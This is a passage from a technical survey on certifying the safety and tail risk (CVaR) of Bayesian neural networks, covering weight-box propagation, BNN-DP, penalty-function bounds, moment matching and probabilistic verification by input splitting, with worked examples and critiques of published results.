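2. Build a weight box around it, extending each weight by a chosen number of standard deviations in both directions.
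3. Propagate the box together with the whole input region T through the network.
4. Keep the box if every possible output lies in S.
5. Compute the posterior probability of each box kept, called its mass, and add up the masses.

For independent Gaussian weights with means μ and standard deviations σ, the mass of a box with sides [l, u] is a product with one factor per weight,

Φ((u − μ)/σ) − Φ((l − μ)/σ)

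where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The random draws only determine where the method looks for safe boxes. The bound holds for any choice of boxes, and a poor choice just makes it lower.

An upper bound on P_safe requires weight boxes in which every network is unsafe. A single input at which all the networks in a box fail is enough to prove that the box qualifies. Wicker and colleagues therefore run an adversarial attack on the sampled network to find a harmful input, then propagate that input with the weight box.

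For decision robustness, they bound the average output. Each box contributes its mass times the largest output over the box and T. The mass outside all boxes is multiplied by the largest output the final activation allows, which is 1 for a probability.

### Overlapping boxes

Boxes drawn around random weight vectors may overlap, in which case adding up their masses counts some networks twice. The intersection of two boxes is another box, so its mass is easy to compute. Bonferroni's inequalities bound the mass of the union above by the sum of the individual masses, and below by that sum minus the masses of all pairwise intersections. Wicker and colleagues use these inequalities, but their printed formula has the signs reversed, which would make the simplest upper bound negative.

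Batten and colleagues discovered that the code accompanying the 2020 paper handled overlaps incorrectly. For each weight, it merged the intervals from all safe boxes and computed the probability of the merged set. It then multiplied these probabilities across the weights, so the result included combinations of weights that no safe box contains.

For example, suppose a network computes w₁ − w₂, where the two weights are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe. The boxes [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1] are both safe and have a total mass of 0.5, while the exact probability of a safe network is 0.75. The faulty calculation merges the intervals for each weight into [0, 1] and returns a probability of 1, because the merged box includes unsafe pairs such as w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

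### From boxes to a CVaR bound

The same ingredients give an upper bound on CVaR. Divide the space of weights and inputs into disjoint cells, and let pᵢ be the mass of cell i and uᵢ a proven upper bound on the loss there. Define a simpler loss that equals uᵢ in cell i and the ceiling M outside all cells. It is at least as large as the true loss everywhere, so by monotonicity its CVaR is an upper bound on the true CVaR. To compute it, start with any uncovered mass at M, then add cells in decreasing order of uᵢ until the total mass is α, counting part of the last cell if necessary. The bound is the mass-weighted average of these values.

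For y = wx, a 10 by 10 grid has cells of mass 0.01, and the largest loss in each cell is at its upper right corner. With α = 0.05 the tail consists of five cells:

(1.00 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.81 + 0.80)/5 = 0.882

The smallest losses, at the lower left corners, give a lower bound in the same way:

(0.81 + 0.72 + 0.72 + 0.64 + 0.63)/5 = 0.704

The exact value, 0.798, lies between them. A single box gives the trivial upper bound of 1, and a 100 by 100 grid gives about 0.807.

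Only cells near the tail need to be small. Six cells have upper bounds of at least 0.8, and splitting only these into quarters lowers the overall upper bound to 0.842. This takes 118 cells, while a uniform 20 by 20 grid reaches the same value with 400.

The choice of cells determines which CVaR is bounded. For the joint CVaR, each cell combines a weight box with a part of the input distribution, and the cell's probability is the product of their probabilities. Checking every weight box against the whole region T instead bounds e, the CVaR over networks of each network's largest loss in T. Splitting the inputs is practical for a rotation, where a hundred cells can cover the single random angle, but for independent noise on 784 pixels it is as hard as splitting the weights.

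If boxes overlap, one can process them in order and credit each box only with its own mass minus the masses of its intersections with earlier boxes, or with zero if the difference is negative. The remaining mass counts as uncovered, so the bound stays valid.

Wicker and colleagues don't compute CVaR, but their bound on the average output is a bound on CVaR at α = 1. In an appendix, they bound the median prediction by sorting boxes by their output bounds and adding up the masses until the total reaches one half. The CVaR calculation above, which averages the top of the same kind of list, follows directly from monotonicity and is not taken from their preprint.

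### What happens to the mass in high dimensions

An interval of ±3 standard deviations around the mean contains 99.73% of the probability for one Gaussian weight. For 1,000 independent weights, the box formed by these intervals contains 0.9973^1000, or about 6.7%, of the posterior probability. Batten and colleagues use the same example to show that the probability inside a box of fixed width shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows.

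| Half-width in standard deviations | 1 weight | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4% | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.73% | 6.7% | practically 0 |
| 4 | 99.994% | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.99994% | 99.94% | 94.4% |

At α = 0.05, boxes with a total mass of 95% or less can't bound CVaR below the ceiling M, because the uncovered mass is at least as large as the tail and is assigned a loss of M. With 1,000 weights, a single box must extend beyond ±4.05 standard deviations to improve on this bound. At ±5, the uncovered mass is 0.00057, and the coverage formula from the previous section gives a CVaR of at most about 0.011M + 0.989u, where u bounds the loss inside the box.

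The required width grows slowly, to about ±5.45 standard deviations for a million weights and 95% of the mass. The loss bound u is the harder problem. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 independent weights, each with standard deviation σ. The sum has a standard deviation of about 32σ, but in a box of ±4.05σ it can differ from its mean by 4,050σ, or 128 of the sum's standard deviations. Interval propagation has to allow for the corner of the box where every weight takes its worst value at once, even though the probability of being near that corner is negligible.

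Smaller boxes would give a lower u, but splitting the range of each of 1,000 weights into just two parts produces 2^1000 boxes. BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, instead takes expectations over the weights layer by layer.

The posterior's width matters as much as the number of weights. If a neuron has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and each weight can vary by ±5 standard deviations within the box, the weighted sum can move by at most 0.04 when the standard deviation is 10⁻⁵, but by up to 3.9 when it is 10⁻³, which is enough to change many classifications.

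### The published results

The 2020 paper reports lower bounds between 0.970 and 0.9999 for four properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons. Interval propagation took 26 to 136 seconds per property and linear propagation 139 to 723 seconds, with 2,000 to 10,500 sampled boxes. The overlap error makes these probabilities unreliable, but the running times are still informative.

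On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues said their bound for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons was within 5% of an estimate from sampled networks. When Batten and colleagues corrected the code and tuned the box width, the average lower bound was 22% for that network and zero for one with two layers of 1,024 neurons. The corrected results therefore do not support the original claim to certify networks with millions of weights, at least on this test.

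The 2023 preprint covers more tasks, and the table lists its main results for Gaussian posteriors. The last column is a direct calculation of the maximum probability mass the stated boxes could contain, assuming all weights and biases are random and every box is centred at the mean.

| Task | Network | Boxes | Reported result | Time per certificate | Largest possible mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
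| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 networks with 125 hidden units each | 5 of ±2.5 standard deviations | P_safe above 0.98 in 74% of 1.8 million input regions | 0.54 s | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Strength of concrete | 100 hidden units | 10 of ±2 | P_safe above 0.7, typically up to an input change of 0.03 | 1.7 s | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| MNIST | 128 hidden units | 5 of ±2.5 | correct decisions on average up to a pixel change of 0.075 | 25 s | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
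| Two kinds of traffic sign | convolutional, 471,000 parameters | 3 of ±3 | 53.8% of 250 images certified for pixel changes up to 2/255 | 34 s | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |

With so little mass in the boxes, the formulas in the preprint should give a lower bound of almost zero on P_safe, and lower and upper bounds of about 0 and 1 on every class probability. The reported figures therefore don't follow from the stated formulas and settings. Batten and colleagues examined only the 2020 code, so we can't tell from their correction where the discrepancy comes from. Until someone recomputes the masses, these figures are weak evidence that the method works at this scale.

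In the traffic-sign experiment, Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images without training the network specifically for robustness. With that training, the network classified 72% of test images correctly, compared with 98% without it.

### Growing the boxes until the check fails

Wicker and colleagues fix the width of the boxes in advance. A box that is too wide fails the safety check and contributes nothing, while one that is too narrow holds almost no probability mass. Batten and colleagues instead start with a small box, enlarge it repeatedly until the check fails, and keep the last safe box. They call this pure iterative expansion (PIE). With the same sampled weights and initial width, its bound is never lower than the fixed-width bound, because both methods make the same first check and PIE can only enlarge the boxes that pass.

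Their second algorithm, gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE), also uses the gradient of the safety margin with respect to the weights. If increasing a weight makes the output safer, the box extends further in that direction than in the other. If the gradient is zero, as it is for weights that feed an inactive ReLU, the box extends further in both directions. The gradient describes only small changes, so the enlarged box still has to pass the safety check.

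The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe. All three methods use the same number of bound-propagation runs per image. A name such as 2×512 means two hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

| Network | Permitted input change | Fixed boxes, corrected code | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1×128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1×512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2×256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
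| MNIST, 2×512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2×1024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2×50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Expansion helps most in networks with one hidden layer. Computing the gradients adds at most 3.3% to the running time, and using them raised the bound for one CIFAR-10 image from 36.5% to 97.8%. But the first five networks in the table have posteriors with standard deviations of only about 10⁻⁵, so they are close to networks with fixed weights. The CIFAR-10 network has random weights only in its last three layers, and its bound remains low even though the input is fixed.

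The 58% is an average, and the lower bound on P_safe varies widely between images. For a network with one layer of 256 neurons, it was either above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89% of the correctly classified images. When it is above 99.9%, the boxes are useful for bounding tail risk. If every network in the boxes classifies the image correctly throughout T, the worst margin in T is at most 0 for those networks and at most 1 for the others, so its 5% CVaR is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. Proving a negative CVaR would require the boxes to pass a slightly stricter check. When the lower bound on P_safe is below 0.1%, the CVaR bound is practically 1, the largest value the margin can take.

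### Unbounded losses

A Gaussian weight can take any value, so a finite number of bounded boxes always leaves some probability mass uncovered. If the loss has no upper limit, that mass makes the CVaR bound infinite, however small it is, because nothing in the calculation limits the loss outside the boxes.

For class probabilities the problem doesn't arise. For regression error, one can truncate the posterior and deploy the truncated version, which changes the BNN, or bound the contribution from outside the boxes separately. If η is the uncovered mass and t is not negative, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected excess over t from outside the boxes to

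√(η · E[Z²])

With E[Z²] ≤ 1 and η = 10⁻⁶, this adds at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 to the CVaR bound. The limit on E[Z²] must be proved from properties of the posterior, the inputs and the network, since the boxes do not bound it.

### When the mass is not a simple product

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a list of networks, for which Wicker and colleagues use boxes of zero width, each containing one network. A box's mass is exactly its network's share of the list, so with 1,000 different networks each box has a mass of 0.001. A network that appears several times, as can happen when the sampler rejects a proposed move, counts each time. Together the boxes contain all the mass, whatever the number of weights, and propagation involves no weight intervals. In the collision-avoidance task, computing a bound took 0.073 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for a Gaussian posterior.

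As with sampling from a stored list, "exact" applies only to the list and not to the posterior from which it came.

When a Gaussian posterior has correlated weights, the mass of a box is no longer a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Wicker and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo integration for such posteriors, but this reintroduces sampling error and makes the certificate statistical. A simple deterministic alternative is to add up the probabilities that each weight lies outside its interval, which gives an upper bound on the uncovered mass for any correlation. For 1,000 weights and a box of ±5 standard deviations, this bound is 0.00057, almost the same as the exact value for independent weights.

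### Rounding errors

The proofs behind bound propagation assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the network from rounding in the program that certifies it. It considers networks with fixed weights and a certificate based on how fast the output can change with the input.

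Murray tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a formally verified implementation. It still certified some inputs as robust even though the network, running in ordinary single precision, classified a nearby input differently. For normally trained networks, he found such failures only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none when he searched at the usual distances. He then added a constant of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but it increased rounding errors in the output about a millionfold. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images at the standard distance, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

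Rounding errors in both the certifying program and the network can affect bound propagation through weight boxes. The program can account for its own errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To cover the network's rounding, one also has to bound how far its computed output can differ from the exact output, and add that difference to the loss bound in each cell.

Rounding can also distort the masses. A Gaussian weight lies within ±6 standard deviations of its mean with probability about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision rounds to exactly 1. With a million independent weights, the program would report no uncovered mass, while the true figure is 0.002. At α = 0.05, the reported CVaR bound could then be too low by up to 4% of the difference between the loss bound inside the box and the ceiling M. The program can avoid this error by calculating the small outside probabilities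 directly and adding them, rounding up at each step.

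## Bounding the expected excess layer by layer

Weight boxes give loose bounds because each bound must hold for the worst combination of weights in its box. BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, instead averages over the weights one layer at a time. It bounds the posterior mean of the network's output for every input in T. With one more rectifier at the output, the same calculation bounds the expected excess over a threshold, and therefore the joint CVaR.

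The gain from averaging is largest when a neuron adds up many weights, because BNN-DP uses the actual distribution of their sum.

### Working backwards from the output

The letters DP stand for dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by starting from the last one. BNN-DP treats the layers as the steps. Let h be the function of the output whose mean we want, and let z be the values that enter a layer. For the last layer, define

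V(z) = average of h(Wz + b) over that layer's weights W and biases b

and for each earlier layer

V(z) = average of V_next(ReLU(Wz + b)) over that layer's weights and biases

At the first layer, z is the input x and V(x) equals E_w[h(f(x, w))]. Each step averages over a single layer, because V_next already contains the average over all later layers.

The exact functions V are too complicated to compute, so BNN-DP replaces each with two piecewise linear functions, one above it and one below. A function that lies above V_next everywhere also has a larger average, so the upper bound stays valid at each layer back to the input. Finally, BNN-DP finds the largest value of the upper function over T.

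### One step in numbers

For fixed z, a weighted sum of Gaussian weights is exactly Gaussian, with a mean m and a standard deviation s that depend on z. The mean after the rectifier has a closed form, in which φ is the standard Gaussian density:

E[ReLU(ζ)] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

As an invented example, take a neuron that computes ReLU(wx − 1), where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 and x lies in [1, 2]. Then m = x − 1 and s = x/2, and the formula gives 0.199 at x = 1, 0.613 at x = 1.5 and 1.083 at x = 2. Adams and colleagues prove that this mean is convex in the layer's input. A straight line through the two end points therefore lies above it, and a tangent, here at x = 1.5, lies below:

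0.907x − 0.748 ≤ E[ReLU(wx − 1)] ≤ 0.884x − 0.684

The two lines are at most about 0.04 apart on [1, 2]. By comparison, in a box of ±5 standard deviations, w can reach 3.5 and the neuron's output can reach 6.

In a regression network with one hidden layer, the average over the last layer is exactly linear because it depends only on the mean weights. One can then add up the lines for the hidden neurons, using the upper line where the mean output weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative.

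Deeper networks need more work because V_next is no longer linear, and a single linear function cannot closely approximate a curved one over the unbounded range of a Gaussian. BNN-DP divides the range into a box containing most of the probability and the region outside it, with a different linear function for each. For each region, it needs the region's probability and its contribution to the mean of each neuron. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments. The basic method's computational complexity is polynomial in the number of layers and neurons, but splitting the box further can require exponentially many regions.

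Two of the printed formulas for these regions need correcting. The formula for a neuron's contribution omits the probability that the other neurons also lie in the region. With two independent neurons that each lie in their interval half of the time, it gives twice the true value. The bound for an unbounded region, m/2 + s/√(2π) for a positive mean m and spread s, fails if the region starts below the mean. With a mean of 1, almost no spread and a region that starts at 0, the true value is 1 but the formula gives 0.5. Replacing m/2 with m fixes this. Either error can make an upper bound too low, and the paper does not show whether the code contains the same errors. Regression with one hidden layer uses neither formula.

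### Independence between layers

The recursion is only correct if the weights of different layers are independent. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w and then by v, where the two weights are always equal and are 0 or 2 with equal probability. At x = 1 the output is 0 or 4, so its mean is 2. The recursion averages over v and then over w separately. Each average is 1, so it gives an upper bound of 1, which is half the true mean.

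Within a layer, BNN-DP allows correlation between the weights that enter the same neuron, but the weights of different neurons must be independent. Variational inference with independent Gaussian weights satisfies these conditions. For other Gaussian posteriors, Adams and colleagues suggest dividing the space of the correlated weights into parts and averaging over them, which brings back some of the computation that weight boxes require.

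They also describe a version for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and dropout that averages over a finite list of networks. For a list from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one has to propagate each network separately and average the resulting bounds at the end. Averaging layer by layer would combine the first layer of one network with the second layer of another, producing a network that is not on the list.

### CVaR with one more rectifier

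For a fixed threshold t, the excess of a scalar output y is max(y − t, 0) = ReLU(y − t). It is therefore enough to add a rectifier with bias −t at the output and run the recursion. If U(t) is the resulting upper bound on the mean excess over all inputs in T, then

joint CVaR ≤ t + U(t)/α

for every input distribution on T that is independent of the weights. This is the earlier repair with a common threshold, with U(t) in place of the exact maximum. Adams and colleagues don't mention CVaR, and the step from their recursion to this bound is a direct derivation, not a result from their paper.

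For example, if the output at some input is Gaussian with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the rectifier formula at t = 0.4 has m = −0.2 and s = 0.1 and gives an expected excess of 0.00085. At α = 0.05 the bound is 0.417, and the exact CVaR is 0.406. The calculation uses no random samples, so we can try any number of thresholds and keep the lowest bound without correcting for how many we tried.

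Unlike with weight boxes, the loss doesn't need a ceiling, because the formula averages over the whole Gaussian tail.

The paper covers two choices of h, the output itself and the softmax probabilities, and allows others that one can bound by linear functions. The excess of an absolute error |y − y*| over t ≥ 0 is the sum of two rectifiers, one for predictions that are too high and one for predictions that are too low. For the margin between class probabilities, one can bound the expected excess by dividing the space of class scores into regions, multiplying each region's probability by the largest excess in it, and adding the products. The margin between the raw scores is simpler and has the same sign. Its excess is at most a sum of rectifiers, one for each wrong class.

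An accurate bound on the mean does not guarantee an accurate bound on the CVaR. The rectifier makes the last layer's average nonlinear, so even a network with one hidden layer now needs regions. Dividing by α then magnifies the slack from those regions.

### What splitting the inputs gains

The recursion works the same way in the running example y = wx, where w is uniform instead of Gaussian. For an input x above t, the mean excess over the weights is (x − t)²/(2x), which is largest at x = 1. The bound on the CVaR is therefore t + (1 − t)²/(2 × 0.05), which reaches its minimum of 0.975 at t = 0.95. No smaller bound holds for every input distribution on [0, 1], because the output has exactly this CVaR when the input always equals 1.

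To get closer to 0.798, we have to use the fact that x is uniform. We split [0, 1] into equal intervals, bound the mean excess in each, and average the bounds. The bound in each interval can be a constant, equal to the mean excess at the upper end, or the straight line through the values of the mean excess at the two ends. The line is easy to average because its average over an interval depends only on the mean of x there.

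| Input intervals | Constant bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.950 | – |
| 10 | 0.840 | 0.802 |
| 100 | 0.802 | – |

With ten intervals, linear bounds come within 0.005 of the exact CVaR. The grid over weights and inputs brought the bound down only to 0.882 with 100 boxes, and to 0.807 with 10,000. Splitting the inputs is still impractical when hundreds of pixels have independent noise, but the calculation no longer has to split the weights.

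### Penalty functions instead of a recursion

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, bound the same kind of mean in a different way. Write z₁, …, z_K for the values after each layer, with z_K the output, and choose any function λ_k of the values after layer k. Then

E[h(z_K)] = E[h(z_K) − λ_K(z_K)] + Σ E[λ_{k+1}(z_{k+1}) − λ_k(z_k)] + E[λ₁(z₁)]

with the sum running from k = 1 to K − 1, because all the λ terms cancel. In each term of the sum, one averages over the weights between the two layers and then takes the largest value over all possible z_k. Every choice of the functions gives a valid upper bound, so an optimiser can search for a good one. The best choice turns out to be the functions V of the backward recursion. Berrada and colleagues mostly use linear functions, which make each maximum easy to compute.

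The worked example contains a mistake that shows how the method works. The example amounts to bounding the mean of e^(−X), where X is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 but truncated to [0, 1]. The reported upper bound is 0.37, which is below the exact mean of e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. The calculation uses 1 as the mean of X, but truncation lowers it to 0.540. This error does not affect the theorem. With the correct mean, the linear function used in the example gives a valid bound of 0.659, which is much tighter than 1, the largest value that e^(−X) can take.

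Like BNN-DP, the method assumes independent layers. It also assumes bounded values in every layer. For Gaussian posteriors, Berrada and colleagues truncated each weight at three standard deviations, so the certificate applies to the truncated network. They tested the method on MNIST networks from the 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues. With one layer of 512 neurons, they certified the averaged decision for 74.6% of 500 images, compared with 60.2% for linear bound propagation. With two layers of 1,024 neurons, the figures were 42.4% and 39.4%. The optimisation added almost nine minutes to a calculation that had taken about 17 seconds.

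The method also accepts a set of input distributions. In one experiment, a detector had to recognise images from outside its training classes under pixel noise of at most 0.04. The noise distribution was unknown, except that it was independent between pixels and sub-Gaussian, which implies a mean of zero. Berrada and colleagues measured the detector by the area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random image from outside the training classes as more suspicious than a random image from within them. Using the information about the noise raised the certified value from 5.4% to 23.2%, still below the 50% that a detector reaches by guessing.

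With the excess as h, this method would bound CVaR through the same formula as BNN-DP. That extension is not in the paper either.

### How tight the published bounds are

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the method of Berrada and colleagues, and they cut off the posterior at five and at three standard deviations. For regression, they measured the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the mean output when every input feature may change by a given amount. The table shows averages over 100 test points.

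| Task and network | Input change | BNN-DP | Berrada and colleagues, ±5 | Berrada and colleagues, ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine with two inputs, 1×64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Noisy sine with two inputs, 2×256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 599 | 92 |
| Noisy sine with two inputs, 3×256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 275,408 | 2,882 |
| Kin8nm, 1×64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Kin8nm, 2×256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 9,421 | 2,716 |
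| Kin8nm, 3×256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 3.4 million | 21.9 million |

BNN-DP gives far tighter bounds in every row and takes similar computing time, averaging 8 seconds for the sine task and 13 for Kin8nm, compared with about 8 for its competitor on both. But its bounds also become useless as the network gets deeper. A sine curve stays between −1 and 1, so a width of 14.2 is uninformative, even though the input change is 20 times smaller than in the first row.

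Even the narrow widths can make the CVaR bound noticeably loose. If the slack in the expected excess were a tenth of the 0.044 in the fourth row, it would add 0.088 to the bound at α = 0.05.

For classification, Adams and colleagues looked for the largest pixel change that provably leaves the averaged decision the same. On MNIST, BNN-DP certified changes of 0.0145 on average for one layer of 128 neurons and 0.0049 for two layers of 256, compared with 0.0091 and 0.0023 for the competing method at ±5. On small convolutional networks, the competing method certified larger changes. For CIFAR-10 with two convolutional layers, it certified changes up to 0.00009 in about 250 seconds, while BNN-DP certified changes up to 0.00007 in about 2 seconds.

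Adams and colleagues point out that the competing certificates ignore part of the posterior. When each weight is restricted to within three standard deviations of its mean, a network with two layers of 48 neurons keeps only 0.1% of its posterior mass. The objection is weaker at five standard deviations, where even a network with 100,000 weights keeps about 94%.

### Matching a Gaussian to each layer

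Gaussian moment matching is a faster way to carry a distribution through a network. It computes the mean and variance of each layer's output, treats the output as a Gaussian with those moments, and passes it to the next layer. Because the Gaussian is an approximation, the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. BNN-DP also uses Gaussians, but only for a weighted sum with fixed inputs, where the sum is exactly Gaussian.

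The running example shows both directions. The loss wx has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.220. A Gaussian with these moments has a 5% CVaR of 0.705, which is well below the exact 0.798. For x alone, the Gaussian value is 1.096, although the exact one is 0.975. The mean μ and standard deviation σ do imply a bound that holds for every distribution,

CVaR ≤ μ + σ√((1 − α)/α)

but at α = 0.05 it multiplies σ by 4.36, whereas the Gaussian formula multiplies it by 2.06. For wx it gives 1.21, which is above the largest possible loss.

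Summing many neurons brings the output closer to a Gaussian, but the tails converge more slowly than the centre. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, trained networks with one ordinary and one Bayesian hidden layer on data on buildings' energy use. They then compared two moment-matching methods with random sampling on these networks. Both methods got the mean right but underestimated the tails.

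With 128 neurons per layer, the total variation distance for one of the methods averaged 0.017 and reached 0.064 at the worst test input. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the loss is at most M, a distance d can change the CVaR by up to d(M − t)/α, where t is the threshold used for the bound. At α = 0.05, a distance of 0.017 therefore allows an error of up to 34% of M − t, and a distance of 0.064 is larger than the tail probability α.

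The same authors also predicted the size of French motor insurance claims. For drivers with a poor claims record, moment matching and a sample of 1,000 draws both understated the model's probability of a claim above €80,000 by a factor of 10⁸. The sampled estimate agreed with the exact calculation only at 10¹¹ draws. In this model the expected claim depends exponentially on the network's output, so a small error in the output's tail becomes a very large one. These errors are measured against the fitted model's own tail, not the true frequency of such claims. They may also matter little for a 5% CVaR if the probability itself is tiny.

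Thompson and colleagues avoid the approximation by working with characteristic functions, the Fourier transforms of probability distributions. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of the variables' characteristic functions. This property gives the exact output distribution of one Bayesian ReLU layer with independent neurons, a fixed input and fixed output weights, from which one can compute the CVaR at that input to numerical precision. The method doesn't track correlations between neurons, so it can't give the exact distribution after several Bayesian layers. It also handles one input at a time instead of a region of inputs.

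### What the comparison with RAC-BNN measures

Zhang and colleagues compare RAC-BNN with BNN-DP on the mean loss (α = 1). They conclude that RAC-BNN gives tighter bounds in less time on complex tasks. The table lists the widths they report, with run times in brackets.

| Task | BNN-DP | RAC-BNN, H = 0.1 | RAC-BNN, H = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine, one input | 0.065 (6.1 s) | 0.2 (0.8 s) | 0.1 (1.6 s) |
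| Kin8nm | 0.137 (7.9 s) | 0.2 (1.0 s) | 0.1 (1.9 s) |
| MNIST | 1.572 (25.0 s) | 0.2 (1.1 s) | 0.1 (4.1 s) |

In RAC-BNN, the user chooses the permitted error H, and the method draws as many samples as its formula requires. The width is therefore 2H on every task rather than an experimental result, and with enough samples it could be 0.01.

The two widths also measure different things. RAC-BNN's interval bounds a single number, the average loss over random inputs and weights. BNN-DP's width is the distance from a lower bound on the smallest posterior mean in T to an upper bound on the largest, so it includes the real variation of the mean across inputs. In the running example, the mean of wx over the weights is x/2, which ranges from 0 to 0.5 over the inputs. Even with exact bounds, BNN-DP's width would be 0.5, while RAC-BNN would correctly give an interval of width 0.1 around 0.25.

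The 1.572 on MNIST therefore doesn't show how loose BNN-DP is. The result is nearly uninformative, since the margin can vary by at most 2, but Zhang and colleagues don't state how much the pixel values could change in this comparison. If it was 0.1, as in their other MNIST experiment, that is almost seven times the largest average change at which Adams and colleagues certified MNIST decisions. A deliberately chosen change of that size may actually move the mean margin most of the way from −1 to 1.

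The comparison supports the narrower claim that sampling quickly gives a short interval for the average loss under a known input distribution, even for image networks, if the sampled pairs are independent and the user accepts a small failure probability. Sampling provides no guarantee for the worst input in T or for a different input distribution.

A fairer test would use both methods to bound the same quantity. For the average under one input distribution, it would average BNN-DP's upper function over that distribution and compare the result with the upper end of RAC-BNN's interval. A second test could measure BNN-DP's slack over a region by searching T for the highest and lowest mean loss and comparing their difference with the reported width. Neither paper includes either test, or a comparison at any tail fraction below 1.

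## Enclosing the output distribution, and mixing sampling with verification

Many verification tools certify the probability that a loss exceeds a limit, not the average excess. A few such probabilities at increasing limits are enough to bound CVaR. The tools usually treat the weights as fixed, so for a BNN one runs them on sampled networks and averages the results.

### From tail probabilities to CVaR

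The expected excess over t is the area under the curve P(Z > s) between s = t and the ceiling M. This curve never rises, so between two thresholds it stays at or below its value at the lower one. Let t = s₀ < s₁ < … < s_K = M, and let p_k be a certified upper bound on P(Z > s_k). Then

CVaR ≤ t + (1/α) · Σ (s_(k+1) − s_k) p_k

with the sum running from k = 0 to K − 1.

For y = wx, the exact tail probabilities at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are 0.0503, 0.0215 and 0.0052. With α = 0.05 and M = 1, the bound is

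0.7 + 0.1 × (0.0503 + 0.0215 + 0.0052)/0.05 = 0.854

compared with the exact CVaR of 0.798. Thirty steps of 0.01 instead of three of 0.1 give 0.803. If t is at least the VaR and the probabilities are exact, the spacing of the thresholds can't add more than one step to the bound.

A step is only worth including if its p_k is below α. At the threshold 0.7, p_k is 0.0503, just above 0.05, so starting at 0.8 gives a slightly better bound of 0.853.

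With a single threshold, this is the coverage formula used earlier for RAC-BNN's polytope, and the bound is just the ceiling M unless the certified probability is below α. The probabilities must also be accurate, because at α = 0.05, overestimating them by 0.01 at every threshold adds 0.2(M − t) to the bound.

### Splitting the input space

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, bound such probabilities from both sides by dividing the input space into boxes and running linear bound propagation on each. If the loss is above the threshold everywhere in a box, they add the box's probability to the lower bound on P(Z > s). If it is below the threshold everywhere, they subtract the box's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1. They split the undecided boxes and continue with the most probable ones.

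To apply this to the running example, we treat w as a second input. On a 10 by 10 grid, wx exceeds 0.7 throughout three cells, and another five are undecided. The probability therefore lies between 0.03 and 0.08. Splitting each of the five into quarters narrows the range to between 0.0375 and 0.065.

Where to split matters when there are several inputs. Under one of their rules, Boetius and colleagues use interval arithmetic to estimate the improvement from splitting each input, then split the most promising one. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier verifier. They prove that, under mild conditions, the two bounds converge to the true probability. They leave rounding errors to future work.

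Their method needs a formula for the probability of a box. Such a formula exists for independent inputs with known distribution functions and for mixtures of such distributions. For correlated Gaussian inputs, one can start from independent Gaussians and add a linear layer that produces the correlation. The method treats the network's weights as fixed. Boetius and colleagues point out that networks usually have far more parameters than inputs, so splitting a BNN's weights in the same way would involve many more dimensions.

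For CVaR, the program should store the loss bounds of each box, not just a yes or no, so that the same boxes can be used for every threshold. One can also sort the boxes by upper bound and average the worst share α, as with weight boxes. The resulting bound is at least as tight as the one from the threshold formula.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use random samples to decide where to divide the input region. They draw half of the points from the Gaussian input distribution and half uniformly, and favour those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A regression tree fitted to these points divides the region into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. Linear bound propagation then checks each box, so a badly placed cut takes extra time but can't produce a false bound.

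The program stops when the undecided boxes have a total probability below a chosen ε. Li and colleagues report that it runs up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound on benchmarks that include collision avoidance and a rocket-landing controller. They begin with a bounded region that contains, for instance, more than 99.999% of the input probability. The remainder, less than 0.001%, counts as possibly unsafe and adds at most 0.0002(M − t) to a CVaR bound at α = 0.05.

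### Splitting the neurons

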